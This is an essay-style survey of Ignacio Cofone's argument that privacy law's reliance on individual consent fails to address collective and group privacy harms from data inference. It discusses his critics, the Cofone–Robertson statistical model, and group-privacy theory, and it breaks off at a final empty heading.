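# Ignacio Cofone on collective and group privacy harms

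## Privacy law's reliance on individual choice, and what Cofone calls the privacy fallacy

Ignacio Cofone, Professor of Law and Regulation of AI at the University of Oxford, argues that companies' use of personal data often causes collective harm, which reaches people through a group or a whole data system. He argues that privacy law handles this harm badly because it mostly gives individuals choices and rights over their own data. He would instead hold companies liable for the harm they cause, even when people have consented to the use of their data.

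Cofone makes the argument most fully in his 2023 book *The Privacy Fallacy*. An earlier article with the legal scholar Adriana Robertson, *Privacy Harms* (2018), supplied a statistical model of privacy loss. The law blog Balkinization (2024) held a symposium on the book, and Cofone replied to his critics in February 2025 in two posts, *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1* and *Part 2*. That May he restated the argument for AI in an Oxford essay, *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*. Cofone (2026) applies it to data brokers, the firms that compile and sell profiles of people, in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*. His Oxford Faculty of Law profile lists current research on "nonmaterial and relational AI harms".

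### Notice and consent

Under the rule of notice and consent, a company may use personal data if it tells people what it will do and they agree, for example by clicking "I agree" when they install an app. In *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* (2023), the first chapter of his book, Cofone traces the rule to 1973, when an American advisory committee responded to the spread of computerised records with a set of fair information principles. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that also polices privacy, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) turned these principles into guidelines, and legislatures from Argentina to Japan later wrote versions into statute. The FTC's list covers notice, choice, access, security and enforcement, while the OECD's has eight entries, but Cofone reads all the versions as aiming to give people more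 control over information about themselves.

Relying on individual choice was a reasonable design for its time. A customer in the 1970s might leave a phone number with a shop so that it could call when an order came in, and both sides knew who held the number and why. People also differ in what they mind others knowing, and individual choice lets each person decide without a regulator deciding for everyone. It is also much easier to enforce, because the FTC mostly has to check whether a company described its practices and followed that description, rather than judge whether the practices are acceptable.

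Alongside consent, modern statutes give people individual control rights, which let each person, acting alone, access, correct, or delete data about them, or move it to another service (portability). Legislatures continue to propose similar tools. Canada's Bill C-36, as Cofone describes it in Policy Options (2026), requires a company to tell a loan applicant that an automated system made the decision, and lets the applicant ask which data it used. The bill does not limit what the system may decide.

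Cofone (2023), in the *Introduction* to his book, calls additions such as portability and the right to be forgotten a band-aid on a system that needs replacing. In *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI* (2026), a submission on the Canadian statute that governs federal institutions, he recommends more specific notices and a broader right to an explanation, and asks Parliament to make institutional accountability an equal aim of the Act. He does not argue for abolishing notices and individual rights, but he objects to relying mainly on them.

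The complaint fits the United States better than Europe. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, consent is only one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. Cofone accepts that the contractual approach is most extreme in the US, but he overstates the role of consent when he writes that EU-style laws hinge on individual consent and control.

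EU data protection law may soon rely even less on individual consent. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed a position on amending the law. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, the Council's text would let developers process personal data to build and run AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on that ground, though its use for training has been legally contested. The text is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027.

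A critique of the consent button alone would miss much of what companies do in Europe. Cofone objects more broadly to any scheme that frees a company from responsibility for what happens after it has collected consent clicks or completed its paperwork. Legitimate interest could become another such formality, although it does at least require the company to weigh the interests of the people concerned.

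### From contract to tort

Contract law governs voluntary agreements, while tort law governs harm that people do to others, even strangers. A careless driver who hits a cyclist, for example, owes compensation although the two never agreed on anything. Cofone's core premise is that privacy law has built on contract and should build on tort. Solow-Niederman (2024) reads him the same way in the symposium piece *Taking Power Seriously*, and adds that, on his account, borrowing from contract has left the law with a mistaken picture of the power between individuals and the firms that trade in their data.

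Cofone observes that courts and scholars disagree about whether privacy policies are notices or contracts. A notice can only tell people about rights that its issuer already has. For example, a sign warning that the owner will shoot trespassers doesn't give the owner the right to shoot anyone. So if a privacy policy is a notice, the company was already entitled to use the data, whereas if it is a contract, the company had no such right until the user granted it. Cofone thinks the contract view is closer to how the law now works. But a contract requires a meeting of the minds, which is a shared understanding of what each side gives and gets.

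Cofone distinguishes privacy policies from phone contracts, which courts routinely enforce even though hardly anyone reads the small print. A phone customer at least knows that she is paying for a phone service, while someone who accepts a privacy policy does not know what she is giving up, partly because companies can infer things from her data that nobody could foresee when she agreed. The company can also change the policy later without asking her, and many of the firms that end up holding her data never dealt with her at all. That last problem is the hardest to fix within contract law, which generally binds only the parties to an agreement.

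In his Oxford essay, Cofone uses a comparison with driving to show what tort would add to data protection law. Traffic law sets speed limits and requires working headlights, but a driver who follows every rule may still be liable for negligence, because no legislature can list every dangerous thing a driver might do. Data protection law similarly requires a company to carry out an impact assessment in some cases, appoint a data protection officer in others, and keep the promises in its privacy policy. But on Cofone's account it has very little that corresponds to negligence, so a company that follows the rules and still does harm usually pays nothing.

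Cofone's main example is Facebook. In 2016 journalists found that advertisers could use the company's tools to keep housing adverts away from users of particular races. After a lawsuit Facebook removed its "ethnic affinity" filter, but this did little because advertisers could use other data in its place. They could get much the same result by selecting people who liked Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. Cofone concludes that Facebook could discriminate while complying with both privacy law and antidiscrimination law. The claim about antidiscrimination law is open to dispute, since American housing law can reach neutral-looking practices with discriminatory effects, but his argument depends only on the claim about privacy law.

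Moving from contract to tort does not get rid of consent, however, because consent is also a defence to many torts. A boxer, for example, cannot sue over a fair punch. Cofone must therefore also argue that clicking "I agree" on a privacy policy is not real consent, and he spends much of the book doing so.

The evidence for that claim is fairly strong. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, whose work Cofone cites, estimated that an average person would need 244 hours a year, about six working weeks, to read the privacy policy of every site and app she used. In another study he cites, fewer than 5 percent of people read them. Simplifying the language did not improve understanding or lead people to choose differently in experiments. Because almost nobody reads the policies, a company gains no customers by writing a more protective one.

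Even people who read a privacy policy may not learn what they are agreeing to. In *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?*, a January 2026 episode of the Oxford podcast *Accelerating AI Ethics*, Cofone gave the example of the common phrase "we share data with third parties". It could mean that the company rents space on a secure server, passes the data to advertisers, or sells it to brokers, and the risks are very different. He said that people who click have agreed to something but have not consented, because consent requires some understanding of what one is consenting to. He made the same distinction in answering Nikolas Guggenberger, a contributor to the symposium. Cofone wrote that consent matters in privacy, but that he discounts online agreement at scale because it does not amount to consent in any meaningful sense.

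### The privacy fallacy

The privacy fallacy, which gives Cofone's book its title, concerns what the law counts as harm. As Cofone defines it, a person, court or legislature commits the fallacy by believing that privacy has value in itself while also believing that, when it comes to protecting privacy, only tangible consequences such as lost money or physical injury are real, so preventing them protects privacy well enough. *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024) describes the fallacy as a habit of the legal system, which accepts privacy's intrinsic value in theory but protects it only as a means to other ends.

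Cofone calls this a contradiction. If privacy has value in itself, invading it can cause harm without any tangible consequence, which the second belief denies. If the harm depended on some further loss, the value would lie in avoiding that loss and not in privacy. His gravest example is Tyler Clementi, a Rutgers University student who died by suicide after his roommate spied on him through a webcam while he was with another man. Cofone argues that anyone who thinks preventing the death would have remedied the invasion of Clementi's privacy has fallen for the fallacy.

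A common argument against privacy is that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Eric Schmidt, when he ran Google, suggested that people who do not want others to know about something perhaps should not be doing it. The American judge Richard Posner made the economic argument that people want privacy so they can hide discreditable facts and get better terms from others than they deserve.

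Cofone first replies that people with nothing discreditable to hide may still have something to lose. The staffing company Randstad turned April Cox away after a drug test showed methadone, which she was taking to recover from a past addiction. A drug test reveals much more than an employer should know, and an applicant may refuse it for that reason alone. An employer who sees only the refusal cannot distinguish that applicant from someone who takes drugs at work. Posner's inference from concealment to bad character therefore fails on economic grounds that he would recognise.

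This reply does not yet expose the fallacy, because a lost job is a tangible consequence, and someone could accept everything Cofone says about Cox and still protect people only against tangible consequences. He gave *Accelerating AI Ethics* a stronger example. A worker has an invisible disability and does the job perfectly well. A malicious colleague reveals the disability to an employer who is biased against disabled people, and the employer fires the worker. Cofone counts two wrongs, the unfair dismissal and the outing. Even if a tribunal fully remedied the dismissal, the outing would remain, and a legal system that recognized only the dismissal would leave it unaddressed. He describes the wrong of the outing as someone using the worker's identity against them, rather than as a loss of control over personal facts.

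The charge of contradiction applies to anyone who believes both that privacy has value in itself and that the law should address only tangible harm, including politicians who praise privacy as a fundamental value but pass laws only against identity theft. It doesn't apply to Posner, who never granted that privacy has value in itself, so Cofone has to answer him separately. A legislator might also avoid the contradiction by admitting that intangible privacy harm is real but declining to compensate it because courts cannot measure it or would face too many claims. That view may be mistaken, but it is consistent, and refuting it requires a workable account of privacy harm and of how courts could put a figure on it.

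Cofone thinks the fallacy does the most harm when combined with notice and consent. If only tangible losses count and each person can weigh them before clicking, protecting privacy becomes each person's own job. That reasoning depends on an injury having one victim, one wrongdoer and one decision that might have prevented it. Cofone's cases often lack one of the three. Clara Sorrenti, a trans woman, faced death threats and had to flee her home after users of the website Kiwi Farms pooled information about her. As he describes it, harassment in law requires several contacts by the same person, so if a site coordinates many people who each contact the victim once, she can be harassed without any of them meeting the legal definition of a harasser. In surveillance pricing, the subject of his Policy Options article, a company charges a customer more because of what it has learned from other people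 like her, even if she has shared nothing herself.

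## How data about one person exposes others, and why consent cannot stop it

A customer who pays more because of what a company knows about people like her has lost some privacy, even though she may have disclosed nothing. Describing that loss precisely requires a definition of privacy that does not depend on disclosure. In their statistical model, Cofone and Robertson define a person's privacy by how uncertain someone else is about her.

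### Privacy as an observer's uncertainty

In their main example, Ben is thinking of hiring Abby and wants to know how good an employee she would be. They call this unknown fact Abby's "type", which could also be her wealth or the most she would pay for something. Ben cannot observe it directly, but he has a rough idea of what workers in general are like, so he starts with a probability distribution in which values near the average are likely and extreme values are not. He then picks up signals, such as where she went to college or how many jobs she had last year, and the distribution usually narrows as he combines them.

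Abby's privacy in relation to Ben is the standard deviation of that distribution, which measures how widely the plausible values spread around their average. She loses privacy when the standard deviation falls.

The article's appendix works this out for the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Ben's starting distribution has a standard deviation of σ₀. He then observes N independent signals, each equal to Abby's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of s. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, his new standard deviation is:

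σ_N = √[ s²σ₀² / (Nσ₀² + s²) ]

More signals, or more accurate ones, make it smaller. With endless signals it reaches zero, and Abby has no privacy left on that point.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an online travel agent wants to know the most Abby would pay for a flight. The average across travellers is $100, with a standard deviation of $10. Abby has never used the site, but a friend has uploaded a contact list that shows where she lives and works, and the agent has years of purchase data from people in similar places. From that data, it predicts that she would pay $110, and its prediction errors have a standard deviation of $5. With σ₀ = 10, s = 5 and N = 1, the formula gives √(2500/125) = √20, or about 4.5.

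The agent's best estimate is now $108, a weighted average of the prediction and the general average. It can be 95 percent confident that Abby's limit is between about $99 and $117, compared with $80 to $120 before. She has lost more than half her privacy about her limit without disclosing anything. A second independent signal of the same quality would reduce the standard deviation to 3.3, and she would lose much less privacy than she did from the first.

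The 2018 article does not discuss a case like this. Its signals are clues about one person, and the extension to other people's data comes from Cofone's later work. The formula allows this extension because it depends on how accurate a signal is, not on who supplied it. The formula assumes, however, that the agent's prediction is independent of what the agent already believed. If the prediction already took the general average into account, the agent should not average the two again. The standard deviation would then fall to 5, which hardly changes the result.

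Treating privacy as a matter of degree also avoids a mistake that Cofone finds in several court decisions. In 1997 Pamela Anderson and Tommy Lee sued *Penthouse* for printing stills from an intimate tape stolen from their home. The judge dismissed the case because the material had already appeared elsewhere. But in Cofone and Robertson's terms, each observer has a separate distribution. If Ben breaks into Abby's home, he narrows his own, and if he then tells Caroline what he found, he narrows hers. By the same reasoning, Anderson lost more privacy with each new group of readers.

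A privacy loss is not in itself a wrong. Abby loses privacy when she tells a friend about her day, and she may be glad to do so. The article assumes only that people usually like privacy for its own sake and that they mind a given loss more when they have little privacy left. Later signals tend to reveal less, but a loss of the same size hurts more, so under the model the tenth signal could bother Abby more or less than the first.

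### Confident mistakes

Now suppose that the most Abby would really pay is $90. The travel agent's prediction of $110 is badly wrong, but the standard deviation is still 4.5, because the formula does not use the content of the signal. Measured privacy falls as much as before, even though the agent now knows less, since its best guess has gone from $10 too high to $18 too high. The standard deviation measures an observer's confidence, which is a good substitute for knowledge only if the signals are right on average, as the article assumes.

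Cofone and Robertson treat the injury from false signals as reputational. A misleading story about Abby shifts the centre of Caroline's distribution of beliefs about her and may even widen it. Their example is a lurid allegation about David Cameron's student days, which most people had never considered. It made them less sure about him, so his privacy, measured by their uncertainty, increased. For a yes-or-no fact, if an observer's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten, the standard deviation rises from 0.001 to 0.3.

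Separating privacy from reputation makes sense for a newspaper story, even if it sounds odd to say that Cameron gained privacy. But the distinction covers less of what Cofone now worries about. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* argues that inferences can do harm without being accurate. A data broker that gives a stalker five possible addresses, one of them right, has made his search much easier. The model can handle that example because the list as a whole is informative. It has more trouble with a system that wrongly infers that a woman has had an abortion or has HIV, because others can use the inference against her even though they have learned nothing true.

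So the standard deviation cannot measure everything that Cofone wants the law to address. False inferences are better treated as a separate injury, but they do not weaken his case against consent, because a person who clicks "I agree" can foresee a company's false conclusions no better than its true ones.

### The argument against consent

Cofone's Oxford essay contains most of the argument. It can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

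1. AI systems draw conclusions about a person from patterns in many people's data.
2. People cannot foresee those conclusions when they click "I agree".
3. When one person discloses data, she also reveals something about others.
4. Therefore, whether an individual agreed is a poor test of whether a use of data is harmful.

On *Accelerating AI Ethics*, Cofone pointed out that TikTok can guess a new user's tastes within minutes, although she has told it almost nothing, because it compares her swiping with its data on other users. Deleting her records would not remove this ability, because the patterns come from the whole population, as he argues in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*. Removing names from the records does not help much either, since a company can learn a pattern from nameless data and apply it to someone whose name it knows. In *The Consent Illusion*, Cofone (2023)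 lists de-identified data, inferences and relational data among the things that consent rules fail to capture.

It is more debatable whether people can foresee what their data will reveal. Cofone gives surprising examples. Uber uses even phone battery levels to estimate prices and demand, Spotify builds personality profiles from what people listen to, and language models trained on online forums learn to predict mental health traits from how someone writes. A user may knowingly share her location or playlists with no idea what a company will infer from them. The 2018 model allowed for some uncertainty of this kind. If Abby does not know how much Ben will learn, she assigns probabilities to the possibilities and acts on her best guess, but someone clicking through a privacy policy usually has no basis for such a guess.

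The premise holds for open-ended agreements, which are the usual kind, but much less well for narrow ones. A company could list the conclusions it draws, and a law could limit it to those. Someone who lets a fitness tracker count her steps, with every other use forbidden, doesn't need to predict what an insurer might infer from them.

The premise about other people covers two situations. In the first, the people are connected. When hackers broke into the genetic testing company 23andMe, they obtained its customers' data and, with it, probable facts about relatives who had never sent a sample. Tyler Clementi had no Twitter account, yet his roommate spread the webcam video there. A stalker may locate a woman from pictures her friends post. In cases like these, a particular person's disclosure exposes another particular person, and the first person's consent cannot count as the second's.

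In the other situation, the people are merely similar and may be strangers, like Abby and the travellers whose purchases predicted hers. One more customer among millions barely changes a prediction, so for strangers, Cofone overstates the effect when he writes that every time anyone shares data, they reveal information about people who share their connections or traits. His own point about deletion implies this, because if removing one person's records leaves the predictions intact, adding them can have revealed very little about anyone else.

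The premise that one person's data exposes others is better stated about many people's disclosures taken together, and that version is a stronger objection to relying on consent. A person who refuses to share her data gives up the service and gets little protection, because enough others have agreed to share theirs. A company does not need most people's agreement, since a well-chosen sample of several thousand can support useful predictions about millions.

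These premises explain why consent is a poor test of whether a use of data is harmful. Cofone describes insurers using data from wearable devices to infer health risks and then raising premiums for entire demographic groups. Even if every device owner had read the privacy policy and gladly agreed, someone in the group who never owned a device would still pay more, and a law that required only consent would allow this.

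Consent is also an unreliable test of harm because some uses of data are harmless or valuable whether or not people agreed to them. Cofone says it would be bad law and bad policy to call all data collection harmful. His example on *Accelerating AI Ethics* was a contact-tracing app that collected only what it needed to contain the pandemic and exploited nobody. He thinks such an app would have done no privacy harm, because of how it used the data.

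Users also give consent too early to control what a company does afterwards, even when they are well informed. *The Consent Illusion* describes a moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the harm from their risks. Once a company has a user's consent, it can profit from practices that harm her.

### Whether better consent would work

Guggenberger (2024), in *Privacy Beyond Consent*, accepts that clicking through unread policies is meaningless, but he thinks Cofone draws the wrong conclusion. He first objects to describing consent as a contract. He sees consent to data processing as a permission, more like consent to a medical procedure, because it doesn't bind people in the future as a contract does. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw it at any time. He adds that the EU's highest court has rejected the argument that a contract between users and a social media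 platform justifies personalised advertising.

This is right about European law, but it does not refute Cofone's premises, since none of them is about contracts. A person needs to know what she is permitting even if she can withdraw permission later, and withdrawing it does not undo what a company has learned from everyone else. Hartzog and Solove (2026), in *Privacy as Contract?*, support Cofone on the narrower question of whether contract law could repair privacy policies. They argue that even a reformed contract law would not balance the power of companies and consumers, because it relies on the same model of individual control that has failed in privacy law.

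Guggenberger's point about strict consent is harder to answer. Illinois and Texas have relatively demanding consent rules for biometric data, such as face scans. Companies have withdrawn several products and paid billions of dollars in fines. Lawmakers could go much further and require a platform to send someone to sit down with each user before showing her a personalised advertisement, just as an anaesthetist has to explain the risks to each patient before surgery. No platform could do this for all its users, so most would have to abandon personalised advertising. Consent would then work mainly as a limit on how companies use data, and Guggenberger thinks consent this strict would be more radical than any liability regime.

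Cofone largely accepts this. He quotes Guggenberger's remark that meaningful consent is incompatible with the business model of extracting data to manipulate behaviour, and adds that prohibitions on high-risk practices should supplement it. He also clarifies that he discounts only online agreements at scale, but this is hard to reconcile with his book. In a passage Guggenberger quotes, Cofone writes that data protection law would ideally "abandon consent provisions".

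Illinois's experience shows that consent rules can stop harmful uses, at least where a company needs something from each person, such as a face scan. They can also protect people who were never asked for consent, if the company drops the product altogether. They are weaker against predictions based on a person's similarity to others, because a company could get informed consent from a small group, build a model from their data, and apply it to everyone else.

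A legislature could close part of that gap by requiring permission from the person a prediction is about, as well as from the people whose data was used to make it. Abby would then have a say before the travel agent used its estimate to set her fare. Cofone's arguments about foresight would be much weaker here, because the company would be asking about one known use. But refusing might count against her, as it does for the job applicant who declines a drug test. And when an insurer raises premiums for a whole group, it makes no separate prediction about any member, so the added requirement would not apply.

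Guggenberger also doubts that the law can judge harm without considering consent. Nobody wants to lose an arm in a car accident, so a court can call the injury a harm without asking about the victim's wishes. But whether sharing an intimate photograph is harmful depends on what the person in it wanted. Cofone replies that a well-designed liability system would apply an objective standard and not examine individual preferences.

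Guggenberger has the better argument on intimate images. The same photograph can be a welcome gift or a serious abuse, usually depending on whether the person in it agreed. Under an objective standard, a court could ask how a reasonable person would feel about having the picture shared against her wishes, but it would still need to know what those wishes were. *The Consent Illusion* already allows for this, because it treats refusals as a valid form of consent even in the information economy. This asymmetry is sensible because a person needs to understand what might follow from a use to permit it, but can refuse it just by knowing that she does not want it.

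Other critics defend individual control more broadly. Kaminski (2024), in *Data Protection*, agrees that rights such as access and correction work badly in practice because the data economy is so complex, but calls individual rights "necessary, not sufficient". In Kaminski's view, they contribute to the design of the whole system even when they fail the person using them, partly because an individual's claim can bring a company's conduct before a court. Most of what Cofone says is compatible with this view. Kaminski reports that Cofone thinks the rights may work for health records held by a doctor but fail against opaque corporate practices at scale. Abby might learn from her file that the travel agent had a prediction about her, but correcting the file would not change the patterns behind that prediction.

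Zeitouni (2026), in *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, separates three claims that critics of control often conflate: that notice and consent fails, that nobody can manage their own privacy in modern digital life, and that control should no longer be a central value of privacy law. Zeitouni concedes the flaws in consent-based rules but resists giving up control as an ideal. Drawing on social and behavioural science, Zeitouni argues that people need a sense of control to be autonomous, form an identity and handle their relationships. Zeitouni would replace the single moment of consent with a continuing negotiation of boundaries, supported by protections for everyone. *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* makes the related argument that critics wrongly reduce control to notice and consent.

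The distinction is useful because people's failure to read privacy policies is not evidence about whether control is worth having. Continuing negotiation would also let a person object to uses of her data that she hadn't foreseen. It would help less with inferences from strangers' data, because she may never learn that there is anything to negotiate. Giving much weight to perceived control is also risky, since a company can provide a page of privacy settings that makes its users feel in charge while changing little about what it infers. The proposal therefore needs the wider protections Zeitouni insists on.

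Better law could weaken Cofone's premise about foresight more easily than his others, by requiring companies to ask for narrower permissions at the time they use the data. No similar reform would remove the problem of group inference. If enough people willingly share their data, a company can learn about those who do not, however well it explained itself to the people who agreed. Consent can still give a person control over her photographs, her face scans and many direct uses of her own records, but not over what other people's data reveal about her.

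## What makes a privacy harm collective

A privacy loss is not necessarily a wrong, so Cofone must distinguish harmful losses from harmless ones and then justify calling the harmful ones collective.

### Loss, harm and consequence

In his reply to the symposium, Cofone distinguishes between privacy loss, privacy harm and consequential harm. A privacy loss means only that someone has become more certain about a person. He defines a privacy harm as "the wrong of producing unjustified privacy losses for others for private gain" (quoted by Zeide), and adds that this wrong violates the value society sees in privacy. A consequential harm is the damage that may follow, such as identity theft or a ruined reputation.

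Employees lose some privacy whenever their employer watches them. Cofone says the monitoring also harms their privacy when it is exploitative, as continuous surveillance often is, even if nobody loses pay or falls ill. If the employer then sacks someone over what the software recorded, the lost job is an additional, consequential harm.

Cofone compares privacy harm to battery, the tort of touching someone without permission. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient commits battery even if the operation succeeds, because the surgeon has overridden the patient's autonomy. If the operation goes badly, the patient can claim for the injury as well. The comparison explains how a wrong can exist without visible damage. But a touch is usually battery because the person didn't consent to it, and Cofone gives online consent very little weight, so he needs some other basis for calling a loss wrongful.

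Cofone's answer is informational exploitation, which means profiting from people's information with disregard for the harm this causes them. One of his examples is Monica Lewinsky, the White House intern whose affair with President Clinton became public in 1998. He grants that Clinton's infidelity may have been newsworthy, but hundreds of posts, photographs and jokes made the story about her, and publishers earned more from each new humiliation. Cofone would decide whether a particular loss of privacy is harmful by looking at who is involved, what kind of information it is, and how it was collected, used or shared.

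The definitions risk being circular, since a loss is harmful when it involves exploitation, and exploitation means disregarding harm. Cofone's reply to the symposium suggests a way out. It says that a company disrespects people's worth when it profits by increasing their risk of material harm, so the wrong can exist even if that harm never occurs. But this version ties privacy harm to material risk, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that privacy has value in itself. The worker whose colleague reveals the worker's invisible disability would be wronged only because the disclosure endangered the worker's job. The definition that Zeide quotes avoids this result, but it depends mostly on what counts as "unjustified".

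### Four meanings of "collective"

A privacy harm might be collective because many people cause it, because many people each suffer a little of it, because it reaches people through a group they belong to, or because it damages something everyone shares. Cofone gives examples of all four, and they support different conclusions.

Clara Sorrenti's case has many wrongdoers and one victim. After someone made a false report that sent armed police to her home, she moved to a hotel. Users of Kiwi Farms found her there by matching the bedsheet pattern in a photograph she had taken to pictures online. She left the country, and they found her again. Cofone goes too far when he says that cases with one perpetrator and one victim barely exist, since a jealous partner can read someone's messages without a platform's help. But he is right that the platform was essential to what happened to Sorrenti. Responsibility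 for the harm was collective, but the injury was hers, and a court could describe it completely without mentioning any other victim.

Small losses spread over many people pose a different problem. Cofone mentions dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices against their own interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misleading cancellation page costs each of two million subscribers $3. The company gains $6 million, and no subscriber has a reason to sue. Yet each loss is an ordinary individual loss, much like that of someone who buys a defective product. Guggenberger objected that cars and data cause different types of harm, and Cofone agreed that product harms may be systematic without being systemic. The $3 losses are systematic in this sense because the same thing happens over and over. They require a procedure that lets many people claim together, but not a new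 concept of harm.

Harm through group membership is closer to what Cofone means by systemic. He describes people as an "interrelated group" whose actions affect one another because data connects them. In the Facebook case, the company sorted its users into more than 5,000 categories, and advertisers who could no longer filter housing adverts by ethnicity could still filter out users interested in Telemundo. A Latina renter who had never liked the network's page might still see the advert, while a student who followed it to practise Spanish would not. The advertiser had made a group that only partly matched the ethnic one. Missing one advert does a renter little harm. But if landlords across a city use similar filters, they can keep neighbourhoods segregated, and a list of individual missed adverts would not describe that harm.

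A group can be harmed without anyone intending it. Cofone notes that credit-scoring systems have disproportionately rejected minority applicants even without data on race, because postcodes and purchases can serve as proxies for it.

Cofone's example of insurers using data from wearable devices is less conclusive. A woman who owns no device clearly pays a higher premium because of her demographic group, but it is less clear that anyone has wronged her. Insurers have long charged young drivers more than older ones, and many people think that fair. Cofone uses the example to show that the same practice can be harmful in one setting and not in another. A stronger example is companies that price financial products by how badly a customer seems to need them, because they charge the most to the people least able to refuse.

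Damage to a shared good is the most fully collective of the four. Suppose a campaign buys predictions about which voters it could discourage and floods them with misleading messages. A citizen whom the campaign ignored, and who voted as usual, still gets a government chosen in a distorted election, even though she has lost no privacy. Cofone lists democracy among the things that data practices harm, and Zeide reports that Cofone counts democratic self-government among the values that privacy protects. But he develops this point less fully than his account of harm to individuals and groups. The introduction to his book mentions Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data for political targeting, only to date the housing story.

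Cofone's examples best support the idea of harm through group membership. They also give good support to the idea of shared responsibility, but less to the idea that privacy harm injures society as a whole.

### Whether a group can hold a right

If harm reaches people through groups, perhaps the law should protect the groups themselves. In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) ask whether scholars can move from "their" privacy (that of a group's members) to "its" privacy (that of the group itself).

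Floridi's chapter uses a pile of books to explain the difference between a moderate and a strong view of group privacy. The pile is flammable because each book is, but it may be too heavy to lift even though each book is light. On the moderate view, group privacy is like flammability, so a group has a right only because its members do. Floridi's example is a Californian law that lets minors delete what they have posted online, where "minors" refers to each minor individually. On the strong view, group privacy is like weight. Floridi argues that when relatives and friends hold a private funeral, the right to privacy belongs to the mourners together and is not a sum of their separate rights.

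One objection is that there are far too many possible groups, since even thirty people can form more than a billion. Floridi replies that nobody needs to list them, because whoever defines a group starts with a purpose. A retailer that wants to advertise to pregnant women in Oxford, for example, creates the group by choosing the signs that identify them, and that same act can violate the group's privacy. The Telemundo audience fits this description well.

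This doesn't mean that such a group can hold a right. Mourners know one another and can decide together what they want, but people grouped by an advertiser usually don't know that the group exists. In the book's conclusion, Taylor and colleagues accept much of this. One person may belong to a thousand such groups, and a company can change who is in them in a moment, so giving each group a right would be close to impossible. Members may also want different things. If a news website labels some readers male conservative sports fans, one may enjoy the tailored pages, another may dislike them, and a third may be a misclassified woman. Group rights can also hurt a group's weaker members, as when family privacy hides domestic abuse.

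The conclusion also points out that people in imposed groups often have an interest in nobody forming the group at all. A right to prevent this would be a strange one for the group itself to exercise. A more practical suggestion is to let data protection authorities investigate before anyone complains. This would protect people whom companies have grouped without their knowledge, would not require the group to be a legal person, and would be much easier to combine with Cofone's approach.

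The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats groups as potential victims but does not let them bring claims. It prohibits, for example, certain AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a "specific group of persons" due to age, disability or economic situation. Nikiforov (2026), in *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap*, distinguishes organised groups, inferred groups and groups that legislation treats as vulnerable. A trade union is organised, children are a recognised vulnerable group, and the Telemundo audience is inferred. Nikiforov finds that the Act refers repeatedly to "persons or groups of persons", yet offers only individual complaints and leaves collective enforcement to a consumer directive. The GDPR does not solve this problem, because its remedies depend on identifiable people. These rules suit inferred groups least, since their members may not know they have anything in common.

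### Viljoen's alternative

*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) argues that companies mostly want data so they can learn how people with certain features behave and apply what they learn to everyone with those features. Many people therefore have an interest in whether a company collects one person's data, and that person's rights over the data can't represent all of their interests. Viljoen uses the term "social informational harm" for harm to third parties from the use of someone else's data. An example is an insurance customer who owns no wearable device but is harmed by the use of data from people who do.

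Cofone would agree with nearly all of this but differs from Viljoen over what makes the practice wrong. Viljoen argues that turning people into data is wrong when it creates or deepens unequal social relations, and that such inequality matters for its own sake, not only because it limits people's autonomy. For the insurer, this suggests asking whether the new premiums shift costs onto people who are already worse off. The insurer's motive doesn't matter, so the same question applies to a government department or a charity.

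Viljoen also criticises reforms that treat data as an extension of the self, because they lead back to individual claims and remedies. Part of this criticism applies to Cofone, who suggests thinking of people's data as part of them, like their bodies. It applies less to his remedies, since he rejects individual control as the main protection and wants regulators to address risks across the system.

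Viljoen would govern many types of data as a collective resource, through democratic institutions, instead of relying mainly on individual rights. Under this approach, both the winners and the losers from data use would have a say. It could also protect valuable uses of data that strong individual rights might block. The danger is that a majority will vote for cheaper insurance at a minority's expense. Viljoen recognises that democratic governance must give special concern to some minority interests, but a minority may still want a claim that does not depend on persuading the majority, which Cofone's liability regime would offer.

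### Who is wronged

Cofone's account implies that individuals suffer the wrong, although the word "collective" suggests that something else does. Cofone describes privacy harm as an offence against dignity, in which a company treats people as means to its own ends and not as ends in themselves. This Kantian idea concerns what each person is owed, and a demographic group has no dignity of this kind apart from its members'. A company that exploits ten thousand people wrongs each of them, even if it could not have exploited any of them without data about the rest. In Floridi's terms, the harm is like the pile's inflammability, which each part shares, and not like its weight.

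Cofone's theory can reasonably treat the injury as individual and only its causes as collective. This avoids the puzzles about how groups can hold rights, and it gives a victim grounds for complaint even when most of the group is content. It also explains why a company owes something to people who never used its service.

The people a company profits from may not be the people it harms, which is a difficulty for Cofone's account. The insurer profits from the information of device owners, who may be happy with the bargain, while the person without a device pays more. Cofone's definition of exploitation refers to profiting from people's information with disregard for the harm to them. Read strictly, that covers the device owners and leaves her out. Cofone could answer that an inference about her is her information, whoever supplied the data behind it. This is reasonable if the insurer has estimated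 her own risk. If it has only raised the price for everyone her age, her better complaint is that the price is unfair, and Viljoen's account explains that complaint better than an account based on dignity does.

The dignity account applies even less to the citizen in the distorted election, because the campaign treated the voters it targeted as means but did not use her at all. Cofone's theory therefore supports claims by large numbers of individuals better than it supports a claim on behalf of society.

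### Inferences that help people

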